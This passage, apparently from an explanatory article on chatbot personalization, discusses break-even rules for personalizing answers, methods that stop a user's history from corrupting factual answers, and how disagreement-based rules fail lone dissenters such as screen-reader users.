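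The value of such a rule can be calculated by assuming, as before, that predictions for contested and consensus items follow bell curves of equal width. The developer should personalize an item whenever its estimated probability of being contested exceeds the break-even share. The table shows the overall gain in points for two invented products that each gain 12 points on contested items, assuming that this gain doesn't depend on the predictor's score.

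| Product | Personalize everything | Rule with AUROC 0.65 | Rule with AUROC 0.9 | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% contested, consensus loss of 2 points | +2.2 | +2.2 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 10% contested, consensus loss of 4 points | −2.4 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

With the weaker predictor, the best threshold for the first product personalizes 94 percent of items, nearly the same as personalizing everything. For the second product it personalizes just over 1 percent, so the developer might as well turn personalization off. A poorly chosen threshold can be worse than having no threshold at all. For example, if the developer of the first product personalized only the 30 percent of items with the highest predicted disagreement, the gain would fall from 2.2 points to about 1.2.

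Predicting when a user's history is misleading may be easier than predicting when people disagree. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognize questions where the history turns a correct answer into a wrong one. When the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, their method subtracts the change the history made to the activations. This raised factual accuracy by 32 to 72 points and lowered accuracy on personal questions by 1 to 10 points. A version that also made gentler corrections below the threshold lost at most 4 points on personal questions. Replacing the classifier with random guesses removed most of the benefit.

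These results may not transfer to other data. The personal questions came from one dataset and the factual ones from two others, so the classifier may have learned to recognize a question's source instead of the danger. A harder test would mix personal and factual questions on the same subjects and in the same style.

Okite and colleagues avoid the need for a classifier by having one language model answer the question without seeing the user's preferences and another edit the answer to suit them. The share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 20.9 to 18.1 percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 26.1 to 18.9 percent for Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral. A preference model could do something similar by letting a user's history change only the scores for tone, length and format. That would protect the facts in an answer, but a shorter answer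 could still omit Priya's oven temperature unless the model also checked what the answer left out.

### The lone dissenter

A rule that personalizes only where people disagree works badly for someone who disagrees with almost everyone. Suppose 98 percent of users prefer a comparison in a table, but a user who relies on a screen reader needs plain sentences. The predicted disagreement is low, so the rule chooses the table for this user, however often they have chosen plain sentences.

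The mistake barely lowers average accuracy. If q is 0.9, perfect personalization would add only 1.6 percentage points on such an item, although it would raise accuracy for the dissenters from 10 to 90 percent.

The minority user in Personal-LLM dissents from the majority on 67 percent of items, but only 16 percent of items count as contested under the 30 percent rule. So on at least 51 percent of items, the rule would return the majority's choice even though this user disagrees with it. Accuracy could not exceed 49 percent, even with a perfect predictor of disagreement and a perfect model of the user. The separate model for this user reached 71 percent without such a rule.

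The developer can keep most of the protection by treating low disagreement as a reason for doubt instead of a veto. On an item where people split 98–2, the odds are 49 to 1 against a given user being a dissenter, but several past choices can together overcome them. If dissenters are five times as likely as other people to make a certain kind of choice, three such choices multiply the odds that the user is a dissenter by 125, which is enough to justify overriding the majority, but two multiply them by only 25, which is not. This calculation treats the choices as independent, so a cautious developer would require more than three. A user who states the need outright, for example in the chatbot's settings, shouldn't have to prove it through past choices.

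This protection should cover tastes and needs but not factual errors. If a user keeps choosing answers with the wrong date, the developer can count predictions of those choices as accurate and still leave the choices out when training the chatbot.

To test whether a remedy makes a model ignore real dissenters, researchers need to identify them, and one vote isn't enough. On a 98–2 item with q at 0.9, 11.6 percent of votes go against the majority, but only about one in six of those comes from a real dissenter. The rest are mistakes by people who agree with the majority. If researchers ask the people who dissented again, 62 percent of those who dissent a second time are real dissenters, and after a third time the figure is 94 percent. Finding 50 real dissenters with three rounds would take about 3,400 first judgments but fewer than 500 repeats, since most people side with the majority the first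 time and aren't asked again. The researchers could then report how often the personalized model is right for those 50 people and how often it wrongly predicts dissent for everyone else.
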